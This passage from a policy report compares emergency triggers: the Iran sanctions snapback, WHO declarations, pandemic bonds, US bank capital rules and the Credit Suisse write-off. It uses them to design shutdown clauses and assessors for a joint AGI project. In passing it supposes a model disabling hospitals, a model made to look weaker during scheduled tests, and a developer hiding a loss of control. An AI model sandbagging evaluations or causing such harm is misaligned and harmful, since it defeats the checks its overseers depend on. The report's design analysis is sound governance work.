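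The power to restore the sanctions would end when the resolution expired on 18 October 2025. By late August it was too late to begin with a new referral. One made on 28 August could have taken 35 days, and the notice period would then have run until 1 November. An expiry date gives the accused party a reason to prolong discussions and the accuser a reason to act before they are exhausted. The E3 also wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October.

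Both sides tried to move the deadline. The E3 offered to extend the resolution temporarily if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Russia first proposed a six-month extension during which the Council could not consider the deal, which would have prevented a snapback. Russia and China later dropped that restriction, but their draft still set no conditions for Iran. The sanctions returned on 27 September because the Council did not adopt a resolution to keep them lifted. The procedure does not require the Council to determine that Iran is in breach, although JURIST reported that it had done so first.

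The E3 had waited more than six years to complain after Iran stopped fully keeping its commitments. They preferred to negotiate, but they may also have hesitated because a complaint could only restore all six resolutions at once, not the arms restrictions alone. The sanctions would be hard to lift again, because that would take an ordinary resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

### Vetoes after the sanctions returned

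Russia and China still say that no snapback took place and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The E3 (2025) answered that they had followed the procedure "to the letter". Under its own terms, the resolution does not expire if the old sanctions have returned, so whether it expired depends entirely on whether the snapback took place. The resolution names no court or other body to settle the dispute.

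The negotiators reversed the veto for restoring sanctions, but not for the later decisions needed to enforce them. The snapback revived the committee that oversees the sanctions and authorised a panel of experts to monitor them. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reported that a year later the committee had not met, because Russia and China kept blocking it. Guterres proposed experts, but the Council's members never approved them. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate by a year, although eleven members voted for it. The American envoy said that the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Russia and China replied that they would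 not support a committee they considered illegal.

Most of the Council considers the sanctions still binding on UN members, and France has said that it will study how to enforce them. A group of willing states could monitor them together, as happened with North Korea after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring there in 2024. Drafters who want to stop one partner from blocking a response have to consider later decisions as well as the first vote. If a joint AGI project let one member's complaint halt a model but required unanimity to appoint the people who check that it is off, one partner could still block those appointments.

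### The inspectors as certifiers

The Security Council asked the IAEA to check whether Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Separately, the IAEA checks Iran's compliance with its safeguards agreement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires Iran to declare its nuclear material. For both, its staff measure physical things, such as the mass and enrichment of uranium, the number of centrifuges and traces of uranium at places where Iran had declared none. Some of these measurements need an unbroken record. By May 2025, the IAEA had been unable to track Iran's heavy water for more than four years and did not know how many centrifuges Iran had made.

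The inspectors' measurements become a formal finding only when the IAEA's 35-government Board votes on them. In November 2024, the Board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a comprehensive assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. According to a summary of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had not credibly explained nuclear material and activities at three undeclared sites, which the inspectors linked to an undeclared programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for the first time in almost 20 years.

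This works like a hybrid trigger, because inspectors establish the facts and governments decide what they amount to. The Board mainly found that Iran had failed to cooperate over old activities, and did not find that Iran was building a bomb. The Board added that the IAEA's inability to assure it that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council, according to an Associated Press report in Alfapress' *UN*. That resembles OpenAI's "cannot rule out" approach to Astra. The E3 did not need the Board's finding for the snapback, and their notification relied on the Director General's reports.

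Iran called the finding political and announced a new enrichment site. Israel attacked Iran the next day, two days before planned talks between Iran and the United States, and the United States later struck Iranian nuclear sites. A government cannot prepare an operation of that size overnight, so the timing does not show that the finding caused the attack. But it made it easy to see the inspectors' work as a step towards war, whatever they intended.

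Iran then suspended cooperation, and the IAEA lost access to Iran's nuclear sites. The two sides later agreed on a process for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled it after the Board passed another resolution in November 2025 (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In September 2026, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. By then, the IAEA's last figure for Iran's 60% enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, was more than a year old, and nobody could verify where the material was, just when governments most needed to know whether Iran was about to use it.

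A state can stop seeing even an accurate assessor as neutral, because the assessor does not control how other governments use its reports. If a report can lead to sanctions or an attack, the inspected state has a reason to keep inspectors out, and the assessor may be tempted to soften its wording to keep its access. A government that wants to act also has a reason to request a report at a convenient moment. Reporting on a fixed schedule, as the IAEA does each quarter, limits this timing problem, although the Board specially requested the May 2025 assessment.

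Treating a refusal of access as a breach helps with the first problem, but only while there is a penalty left to threaten. The E3 used the threat of sanctions when they made renewed inspections a condition of their extension offer. Once the sanctions were back, Iran had less to lose by refusing. A joint AGI project could keep a similar threat over its members by cutting off access to its models for any member that shuts out the assessors.

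## Declared health emergencies and automatic pandemic bonds

A government that reports an epidemic takes a risk similar to the one Iran took by admitting inspectors, because other governments may use the information against it, for example by banning its travellers or refusing to buy its goods. Two international regimes have relied on such reports to decide when an emergency exists. At the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, the Director-General uses judgment to decide whether to declare an emergency, with advice from an expert committee. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, automatically released money for poor countries when an outbreak met numerical conditions.

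The Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 tested both regimes, as did COVID-19. WHO declared an emergency both times, though very late for Ebola. The World Bank's insurance paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak, and its first COVID-19 money arrived 12 weeks after WHO's declaration.

### How WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations, which cover 196 states, define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. These criteria formally make the definition a hybrid trigger. However, it sets no threshold for cases or deaths, and "extraordinary" is so flexible that the system works much like a discretionary declaration.

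The Director-General must consult the government of the country where the outbreak is happening. If the two agree that it is an emergency, the Director-General can declare it at once and ask the committee afterwards what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee must give its view before the Director-General decides. Neither the government nor the committee can veto the decision.

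A declaration gives WHO little power. The Director-General issues nonbinding temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless WHO renews them. The time limit forces WHO to reconsider but is a weak constraint, since the polio emergency declared in May 2014 was still in force more than eleven years later.

Most of the harm from a false alarm would therefore come from other governments' reactions. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the latest declaration, advises every country against closing its borders, because closures push travellers towards unmonitored crossings. The United States nevertheless banned citizens of Congo and Uganda from entering, according to Anderson (2026), in *WHO*.

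### Late declarations and divided committees

The table shows six declarations, including every one for Ebola.

| Outbreak | Before the declaration | Declared | Committee's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | WHO announced Guinea's outbreak in March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | In favour |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | Committee advised against in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019 | 17 July 2019 | In favour |
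| COVID-19 | Committee split on 22–23 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | In favour |
| Mpox | Committee advised against in June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | Six in favour, nine against |
| Mpox, new strain | No earlier refusal | 14 August 2024 | In favour |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | No earlier refusal | 17 May 2026 | Met two days later and agreed |

In 2014, nearly 1,000 people had died of Ebola in West Africa before WHO declared an emergency. Internal emails later showed that officials had worried a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. An earlier declaration might not have prevented most of those deaths, but the officials' concerns had little to do with the legal criteria for declaring an emergency.

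The same concern affected the committee's advice on Congo. Ebola spread internationally in June 2019 when an infected family crossed into Uganda, but the committee still advised against a declaration because it thought travel and trade restrictions could do more harm than a declaration would do good. AP's *Ebola outbreak in Congo declared a global health emergency* reports that by the time WHO declared the emergency in July, over 1,600 people had died and the virus had reached a city of two million. Congo's health minister accepted the decision but hoped it did not result from pressure by groups seeking funds.

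The committee's worry was reasonable, but it was answering a different question from the one in the regulations. If a certifier withholds a finding because of its likely consequences, outsiders cannot tell whether the condition was met. The members of a joint AGI project could reduce this temptation by dividing the work as the IAEA does, with assessors reporting the facts and governments judging what they amount to.

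The COVID-19 committee split roughly evenly in January 2020 over whether to declare an emergency, and some members disliked having to choose between a full emergency and nothing. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited a week for the committee to agree, although the regulations did not require him to. During that week confirmed cases worldwide rose from fewer than 600 to about 7,800, partly because China was testing more people. The delay probably mattered less than what governments did afterwards, since many made few preparations in February even with an emergency in force.

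Tedros declared mpox an emergency in July 2022 without waiting for agreement. About 16,000 people in 75 countries had caught it, but only five had died. Opponents could point to the low death toll, while he emphasised how quickly the virus had spread through new kinds of transmission. Cases later fell, and he ended the emergency in May 2023. Vaccination and changes in behaviour contributed to the fall, so it does not prove that he raised a false alarm.

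### The "pandemic emergency" and Ebola in 2026

Amendments to the regulations took effect on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). They added a "pandemic emergency", which Health Policy Watch's *The World Has Won* describes as the highest level of alarm. The text in the World Health Assembly's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) requires an existing international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

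- It has spread widely to and within multiple states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of those states' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving the whole of government and society.

A "high risk" can satisfy the first three conditions, so they are partly forecasts, like the FRONTIER Act's test of imminent risk. The amendments put the new tier above the existing emergency, so it does little to help a committee like the one in January 2020, which had suggested an intermediate level of alert below the emergency.

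WHO first had to apply the new definition in May 2026, to an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola, in Congo and Uganda. Tedros declared an international emergency on 17 May but found that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. By then Congo had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and Uganda had confirmed two cases with no apparent link to each other. Tedros said no Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening a committee, according to The Whistler's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*. The regulations allowed this because he had consulted both countries' health ministers.

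The decision came two days after Congo declared the outbreak, but the virus had probably been spreading for a couple of months. Anderson reports that the region's usual tests target a different type of Ebola and missed it. Samples also had to travel 1,700 kilometres, out of a war zone, to a laboratory that could identify the virus. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called WHO "a little late". Tedros replied that WHO supports countries' own work and does not replace it. Both could be right, because a certifier that decides quickly can still be late if the danger went undetected.

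WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that on 19 May the committee agreed with Tedros that the outbreak was an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. The committee gave the same advice in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that Congo had recorded 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, by 17 November. The next day WHO kept the international emergency in force.

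A quick declaration therefore did not prevent Congo's largest Ebola outbreak on record. It could not end the fighting or pay wages, and Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* reports that some health workers had gone unpaid since August. The World Bank's scheme was supposed to provide money at this point.

### How the pandemic bonds worked

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after fundraising to fight Ebola in West Africa had been slow. Its insurance came partly from catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors bought $320 million of these bonds in 2017, and swaps, insurance contracts with a similar effect, brought the total cover to $425 million. Donor governments paid the premiums, and countries hit by an outbreak would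 not have to repay the money.

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) sets out the conditions for a coronavirus. All of them had to hold:

- The outbreak had caused at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank.
- At least 12 weeks had passed since it began.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- At least two countries had each recorded 20 or more deaths.
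- Cases in eligible countries were growing exponentially.

AIR Worldwide, a company that models disaster risk, acted as the certifier by applying a formula to WHO's published figures. Neither AIR nor the World Bank had the authority to approve a payout for an outbreak that did not meet the formula's criteria. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can often use an emergency exception to depart from their capital triggers.

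Requiring every condition to be met protects investors from false alarms but makes the bond more likely not to pay out in a real emergency. The coronavirus trigger had six conditions, counting cases and deaths separately. If each held in 90% of real emergencies, independently of the others, all six would hold in only 53%. The true figure would be higher because the conditions tend to be met together, as a deadly outbreak usually has many cases too. Even so, one badly chosen condition can block the payment.

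### Why Congo received no insurance money

The Ebola outbreak of 2018–20 infected 3,481 people in Congo and killed 2,299 of them, far more than the 250 deaths the insurance required for a payout. But it also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Uganda, the only other country the outbreak reached, had only a handful of cases, so the bonds and swaps covering Ebola, worth up to $150 million, paid nothing.

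The second-country condition measured how far the disease had spread, but Congo needed help because of how many people were dying. Uganda contained its cases, which helped keep the insurance money from Congo. Spread across borders is a sensible measure of pandemic risk, and the Bank can fairly say it had bought insurance against such outbreaks. But the scheme was also supposed to stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics, which means paying before they spread.

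An AI trigger could fail in the same way. Suppose a clause let a joint project shut down a model only after it had caused deaths in two member states. If the model disabled hospitals in one country and killed 2,000 people there, the clause would not apply. Drafters could let either of two conditions trigger the clause, such as 20 deaths in each of two countries or 500 deaths in one.

The Bank's facility also had a cash window, which paid out at the donors' discretion. Australia, Germany and Japan held the votes on its steering body. The window paid $11.4 million in 2018 for an earlier Ebola outbreak in Congo and $50 million in 2019 for the larger one, and the Bank says money could move within days of approval. The window worked better than the formula because the donors could see that Congo needed help. But it depended on their goodwill and on how much cash they had already contributed, and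 the insurance was meant to avoid that dependence.

### When the insurance paid for COVID-19

The payment for COVID-19 took much longer than WHO's declaration.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 24 March | Twelve weeks have passed, counting from 31 December 2019 |
| 31 March | The week in which the growth condition first holds begins |
| 16 April | AIR finds that the outbreak has met all the conditions |
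| 24 April | The first $63.34 million arrives |
| 15 May | The remaining $132.51 million arrives |
| 30 September | All the money has reached the response |

By the end of February, China and Iran had each recorded more than 20 deaths, and China alone had far more than 250, so the conditions on deaths and spread were not holding up the payment in March. The 12-week wait was the main obstacle at first, followed by the growth test. AIR needed two weeks of data for each calculation and three more days to publish the result. The dates when money arrived come from the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* page.

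The growth test could also have hidden a spreading outbreak. Suppose one country has 80,000 cases and no new ones, while its neighbours' 1,000 cases double in a week. The total rises from 81,000 to 82,000, growth of only 1.2%. The Bank's formula was more complicated, but it also combined many countries, so China's slowing epidemic may have concealed rapid growth elsewhere in March.

The scheme paid $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, and the steering body divided it among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. *Consider inequality*, written before the payout, reports that the World Bank Group had already approved a $1.9 billion fast-track package for COVID-19. The Bank's officials and directors could thus approve nearly ten times as much money by judgment before the automatic scheme's formula triggered a payout.

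The Bank argues that the money came early for the countries it was meant to help. When the insurance paid out, the world's poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the global total. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing* points out that those cases came from 59 countries, so the signs of a severe crisis across many countries had been clear much earlier. Countries that can afford few tests may also report few cases even when the disease is widespread.

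### Who supplied the numbers

AIR could not check whether a government had counted its sick and dead correctly. Artemis, a news service covering catastrophe bonds, explained before the sale that payouts would depend on cases and deaths reported by WHO, which relied mostly on governments for those figures. WHO had also helped the Bank choose the triggers and could receive some of the money for its response work. AIR had a conflict too, because it was the only company to model the risk for investors, according to PreventionWeb's *World Bank launches first-ever pandemic bonds*. These conflicts were probably mild, because outsiders could compare the published case counts with the written conditions.

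Governments' incentive to underreport cases was a more serious problem. No country could receive more than $15 million for COVID-19, which would not persuade a government to admit an outbreak if it expected to lose $100 million in tourism and trade as a result. A poor country near the threshold might have wanted to exaggerate deaths, but it would have risked the same losses. Discretionary declarations also give governments an incentive to conceal cases, without paying them anything for reporting.

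WHO can offer countries that report outbreaks little more than praise. In its May 2026 declaration, it thanked Congo and Uganda for "their frankness" about the risk to other states. An AI developer would have a similar reason to stay silent under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, since reporting a loss of control could lead to a shutdown order. A law could reduce this problem by penalising concealment heavily and treating developers that report promptly more leniently.

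Governments also miss cases by accident, and numerical triggers are especially vulnerable to this. Laboratories had confirmed only about 3% of the cases counted when Tedros acted in May 2026. If he had needed the 20% confirmation rate that the bonds required for coronaviruses, he would have had to wait, even though weak testing was one reason to fear a larger outbreak. WHO treated uncertainty about the true number of infections as part of what made the event extraordinary.

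### Why investors wanted strict conditions

Investors need to estimate how likely they are to lose their money and to know that the borrower cannot take it at will. If WHO's declaration had triggered the bonds, investors would have been betting on the judgment of an official whose organisation could receive some of the money. A numerical formula avoided this. The long wait and the second-country condition also excluded small or brief outbreaks, which are more common.

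The World Bank (2017) offered 6.5 percentage points above a standard interest rate on the safer bonds, which covered influenza and coronaviruses. The riskier bonds, which covered coronaviruses, Ebola and some other diseases, paid 11.1 points above it, or about $10.5 million a year in extra interest on $95 million of them.

If investors expected an 8% chance each year of losing everything, the extra 11.1% would leave them 3.1% for taking the risk. If looser conditions doubled the chance to 16%, they would need about 19.1% to keep the same margin, and the annual cost would rise to about $18 million. These probabilities are invented, but they show why donors would have had to pay more or accept less cover to get looser conditions.

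*Consider inequality* reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the insurance conditions. Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the scheme "an embarrassing mistake", according to *The devil’s in the detail*. He blamed governments that wanted an initiative for the G7 and officials attracted by private-sector involvement. *Health as a “global public good”*, a 2017 analysis, reports that the scheme was also meant to establish a global market in pandemic insurance. This gave the Bank a reason to offer terms investors would like, even if they suited poor countries less.

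Donors spent $107.2 million on premiums, and the insurance paid out $195.84 million. Once AIR had certified the conditions, no government needed to find new money in its budget while dealing with its own epidemic, which is an advantage over an appeal for donations. One payout is not enough to show that the insurance was good value, because donors would have lost all their premiums if those three years had passed without a pandemic. The Bank did not renew the cover when it expired in July 2020, although the Devex opinion piece *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argued that the world needed more such preparation.

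### Tying money to the declaration

The Pandemic Fund (2025), a newer fund that finances preparedness in poorer countries, set rules that make WHO's declaration of an international emergency the main trigger for its board to consider emergency money. Because the trigger relies on WHO's judgment, it covers diseases that nobody thought to list, such as mpox, which the World Bank's bonds would not have covered however many people died. It also avoids a 12-week wait, and the prospect of money gives governments a reason to welcome a declaration they might otherwise resist.

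Because of the link, governments that want the money may also press WHO's Director-General to declare an emergency, and donors that do not want to pay may press for a refusal. The Pandemic Fund's board limits the pressure to declare by deciding separately whether to pay. But this means a government deciding whether to report an outbreak cannot be sure that any money will follow.

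## Capital triggers and emergency exceptions in banking

Nobody at the World Bank could override the pandemic bonds' formula when it measured the wrong thing. American banking law has had both a formula and an override since 1991, when Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act. The Act requires regulators to take stronger action each time a bank's capital falls below a fixed level. It also lets senior officials waive a limit on the cost of dealing with a failed bank if they agree that the limit would endanger the financial system. Two banking crises have since tested these provisions, and the override has worked better than the formula.

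### Capital levels that force regulators to act

A bank's capital is what would remain for its owners if it sold its assets at their recorded value and repaid everyone it owes. Capital absorbs losses first. If it runs out, further losses fall on depositors and on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to a limit and takes over failed banks.

Before 1991, regulators could choose how to respond to a weak bank, and they often responded mildly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases. *Bank Supervision*, its report, concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37, and that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest measures available. It recommended "tripwires" that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices.

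Congress tied its version, called prompt corrective action, mainly to capital. The U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* defines five categories of bank in relative terms. A well-capitalised bank, for example, "significantly exceeds" every required minimum. Regulators set the numerical thresholds, and the table shows them for the simplest measure, the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets. Banks must also meet ratios that count riskier assets more heavily.

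| Category | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators must impose further measures, such as a sale of shares or a merger |
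| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | Regulators must normally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank is undercapitalised if it falls below the minimum on any one measure, so the rule is less likely to miss a real problem than the pandemic bonds' formula was. Congress wanted regulators to close a bank while it still had some capital, so that the insurance fund would lose little or nothing.

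### Why capital falls too late

Capital depends on the recorded value of a bank's assets, which can stay high long after their real value has dropped. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital, so its leverage ratio is 8%. It has lent $10 billion to housebuilders who can no longer sell their houses, and it will lose half of that. Until it records the loss, the bank counts as well capitalised. Afterwards it has $3 billion of capital and $95 billion of assets, a ratio of 3.2%. It drops straight from the top category to the third, and regulators lose the time to act that a gradual decline would have given them.

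Bank managers can lengthen the delay. They can lend a struggling customer the money to pay its interest, so that the loan still looks healthy. They can also label bonds as ones they intend to hold until repayment, and accounting rules then generally let them ignore a fall in the market price.

Selling assets to repay debt also improves the ratio. A bank with $3.8 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets is undercapitalised at 3.8%. If it sells $6 billion of government bonds at their recorded value and uses the proceeds to repay debt, its ratio rises to 4.04% and it moves up a category. But those bonds were the assets it could most easily have turned into cash in a run, so the sale leaves it weaker despite the higher ratio.

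Averaging limits the simplest version of this trick, selling assets just before the reporting date. The U.S. Code defines an average as the mean of the figures at the close of every business day. If the bank sold its bonds in the last week of a thirteen-week quarter, its ratio on average assets would rise only to 3.82%. An AI developer can similarly make its model look weaker during a scheduled test, and unannounced tests would help limit this.

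### What GAO found in 2011

Prompt corrective action was little tested in its first decade and a half. Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. Then more than 300 failed in about four years, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the insurance fund. Congress asked GAO to examine how well the triggers had worked.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that went through prompt corrective action and then failed cost the deposit insurance fund money. The losses were about as large, relative to assets, as those of failed banks that had never gone through the process. If the banks had really been worth what their books showed, closing them in time would have cost the fund almost nothing, so the books were probably too optimistic, although assets also lose value in a forced sale.

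This comparison leaves out banks that raised capital to avoid the restrictions, so it understates the value of the triggers. Regulators told GAO that the system encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's inspector general, found that regulators had applied the rules appropriately, but that the reliance on capital and the sudden downturn had made the rules less effective.

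GAO then tested other indicators and found that measures of asset quality and liquidity (how easily a bank can find cash) were important predictors of failure. They were also better at identifying the banks that failed without triggering the capital rules. Of 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to modify the system. Their three preferred options were to include a bank's risk profile, raise the capital levels and add another trigger.

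Regulators already had discretion to act before capital fell, and they often knew about the trouble. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average. Yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or hit a capital trigger. Early warnings help little if officials are free to wait, so GAO recommended triggers that would require early action. The regulators generally agreed, but capital still determined the categories in 2023.

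### Silicon Valley Bank and the systemic risk exception

Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and they lost value when rates rose. By the end of 2022 the unrecorded loss on bonds it planned to hold to maturity was about $15 billion, almost as much as its equity. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss on other bonds and tried to raise capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Regulators still classed it as well capitalised, so the 1991 triggers had not required any action.

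Most of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit. The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs the insurance fund least, which can leave uninsured depositors with losses. The Act allows one exception, when following this rule would have "serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability" and the FDIC's help would avoid or reduce them. According to the FDIC, two-thirds of its own board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury Secretary then decides after consulting the President.

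All of them agreed by Sunday 12 March, and the FDIC protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which regulators closed that day. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), policymakers feared that uninsured depositors would start runs at other banks and cause a wider crisis. It is hard to prove that they were right, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the guarantee. First Republic Bank failed seven weeks later, which suggests that the danger was real and that the exception only partly contained it.

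The exception waives the least-cost rule and does not change the capital triggers. It could limit the damage from a failure the triggers had missed, but it could not make regulators act in 2022, when acting would have been cheaper.

A trigger based on withdrawals would have been more relevant to this bank, but it would have given depositors a reason to withdraw sooner. If they knew that regulators would freeze a bank once it had lost 10% of its deposits, they would rush to withdraw at 8%. A rival would have a similar reason to hurry as it approached the threshold in a fast-track clause.

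### The Credit Suisse write-off

A week later the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over the failing Credit Suisse. They also wiped out about CHF 16.5 billion of Credit Suisse's "additional tier 1" (AT1) bonds. AT1 bonds count towards a bank's capital and pay high interest in return for absorbing losses in a crisis. Some convert into shares, but Credit Suisse's became worthless.

The bonds had a numerical trigger, which required a write-off if Credit Suisse's main capital ratio fell below 7%. The ratio was about 14% at the end of 2022 and never fell to the trigger. The bonds also had a second trigger, a "Viability Event", which depended on judgment. FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator, argued that this event had occurred because the bank had received extraordinary government support in the form of federally guaranteed emergency loans.

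Credit Suisse disagreed at the time. finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue* uses the later judgment to reconstruct the afternoon and evening of Sunday 19 March.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:24 p.m. | Credit Suisse urges FINMA not to declare a Viability Event, because it lacks cash and not capital |
| 6:24 p.m. | FINMA replies that it will order the write-off |
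| 8:00 p.m. | The Federal Council, the Swiss government, adds an article to its emergency ordinance that lets FINMA order one |
| 10:01 p.m. | FINMA issues the order |

FINMA had therefore announced its decision before the government created one of the powers it relied on. The authorities also partly controlled the trigger for official support, since the state could meet the condition by granting the loans. Credit Suisse warned that the write-off would be a gift of about CHF 16 billion to the buyer's shareholders. Its own shareholders received about CHF 3 billion in the takeover, although shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything.

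#### The ruling of October 2025

About 3,000 investors appealed. According to DLA Piper (2025), FINMA argued that its order was a political act of state security that no court could review. The Federal Administrative Court rejected this argument and revoked the order on 1 October 2025. The court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025) explains that Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and that the official support had only provided cash. The contract's condition had therefore not been met, and no statute authorised the order either. The court also found the new article unconstitutional because legislators had already provided for the collapse of a large bank and a bank run was a familiar danger, so the government could not replace their solution by emergency ordinance.

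Part of the problem arose years earlier, when FINMA approved bond terms with a narrower write-off trigger than the law permitted, and it later needed the broader one. Swiss capital rules allowed FINMA to order a write-off to avoid insolvency, but under the bond terms, the usual ways of raising capital also had to be inadequate or unfeasible.

The court's separation of cash from capital is open to criticism. Bahar (2025) argues in *AT1* that depositors fled because they expected further losses, so the shortage of cash was a symptom of doubts about the bank's capital. He thinks that without the write-off, either the merger would have failed or the state would have had to guarantee more than the CHF 9 billion it had promised UBS. His account of the economics is convincing and fits what happened at Silicon Valley Bank. But the investors had bought bonds with written conditions, and a regulator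 that is allowed to read "capital" to include confidence can decide almost freely when to write those bonds off.

Bahar and the court also disagree about who should have decided whether the emergency conditions were met. The court held that the Federal Council had to decide this for itself and could not leave it to FINMA. Bahar replies that FINMA knew the bank's finances better and normally makes such decisions anyway.

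#### The appeal

FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. That court has suspended the ruling, so the bonds remain worthless for now, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. The lower court had not yet decided whether to reverse the write-off, and it has suspended the other cases until the appeal ends. The appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, when Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) discussed its prospects.

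The Swiss Supreme Court has sided with the government in related cases. It upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue when it dismissed a liability claim (Feller and Frey 2026, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*). In October it approved the cancellation of senior managers' bonuses (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* 2026) and criticised the lower court for reading the law too narrowly. That is encouraging for FINMA, but the bond case also depends on the wording of a contract. A US appeals court dismissed investors' claims of about $370 million because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and so had immunity, while arbitration cases continue (SRF, *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab*).

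More than three years after Credit Suisse's bonds were written off, it is still unsettled whether the write-off was lawful. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) reports that the government has since published rules defining FINMA's powers in a Viability Event. Slaughter and May point out that legislation in Britain and the EU gives authorities the power to write off such bonds, so authorities there do not depend on contract terms like Credit Suisse's.

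### Why several keys worked in a weekend

The American and Swiss authorities both acted within days. The main difference is that Congress had decided in 1991 who had to agree and on what, while the Swiss government wrote part of FINMA's authority on the evening FINMA used it.

No institution can invoke the American exception alone. A President who wanted to rescue a friend's bank would need the support of both the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards. The FDIC's board has five seats, and one party may hold at most three, so a two-thirds vote of a full board needs at least one director from outside that party. Vacancies can remove this protection. When Congress reused the design in 2010 for winding up large financial companies, it counted only members "then serving" (U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*), so if the board had only three members, all from one party, two votes would be enough.

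Requiring more institutions to approve an emergency request reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose each of three institutions would wrongly approve 20% of unjustified requests and wrongly refuse 5% of justified ones. If their errors were independent, all three would approve only 0.8% of the unjustified requests, but at least one would refuse 14% of the justified ones. That trade-off would suit a fast-track clause but not a power to stop a dangerous model.

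The officials who must approve a systemic risk exception do not err independently, because they see the same evidence and feel the same pressure. They can also benefit from the power without completing the approval process. In 2008 and 2009, the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommended the exception for five announced actions, but the Treasury made a formal determination for only three. The other two announcements may have calmed markets anyway, and without a determination the Treasury did not have to document its reasons or notify Congress. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2023–24 would have required officials to document the data behind each determination and report to Congress within days. A better rule would apply those duties as soon as officials announce an action.

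A joint AGI project may find it hard to act as quickly as regulators did in March 2023. The officials whose consent was required were already in office, supervised banks every day and could look at the same accounts. In the four-government scenario, the project could require the consent of two of the three partners that had not asked for the suspension, and they could vote in an afternoon. But they would be voting on intelligence that the partner requesting the suspension refuses to show them in full. Unless the partners had agreed beforehand on who could inspect it, the three would have to refuse the request or take the claim on trust.

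## How an independent assessment body could be built

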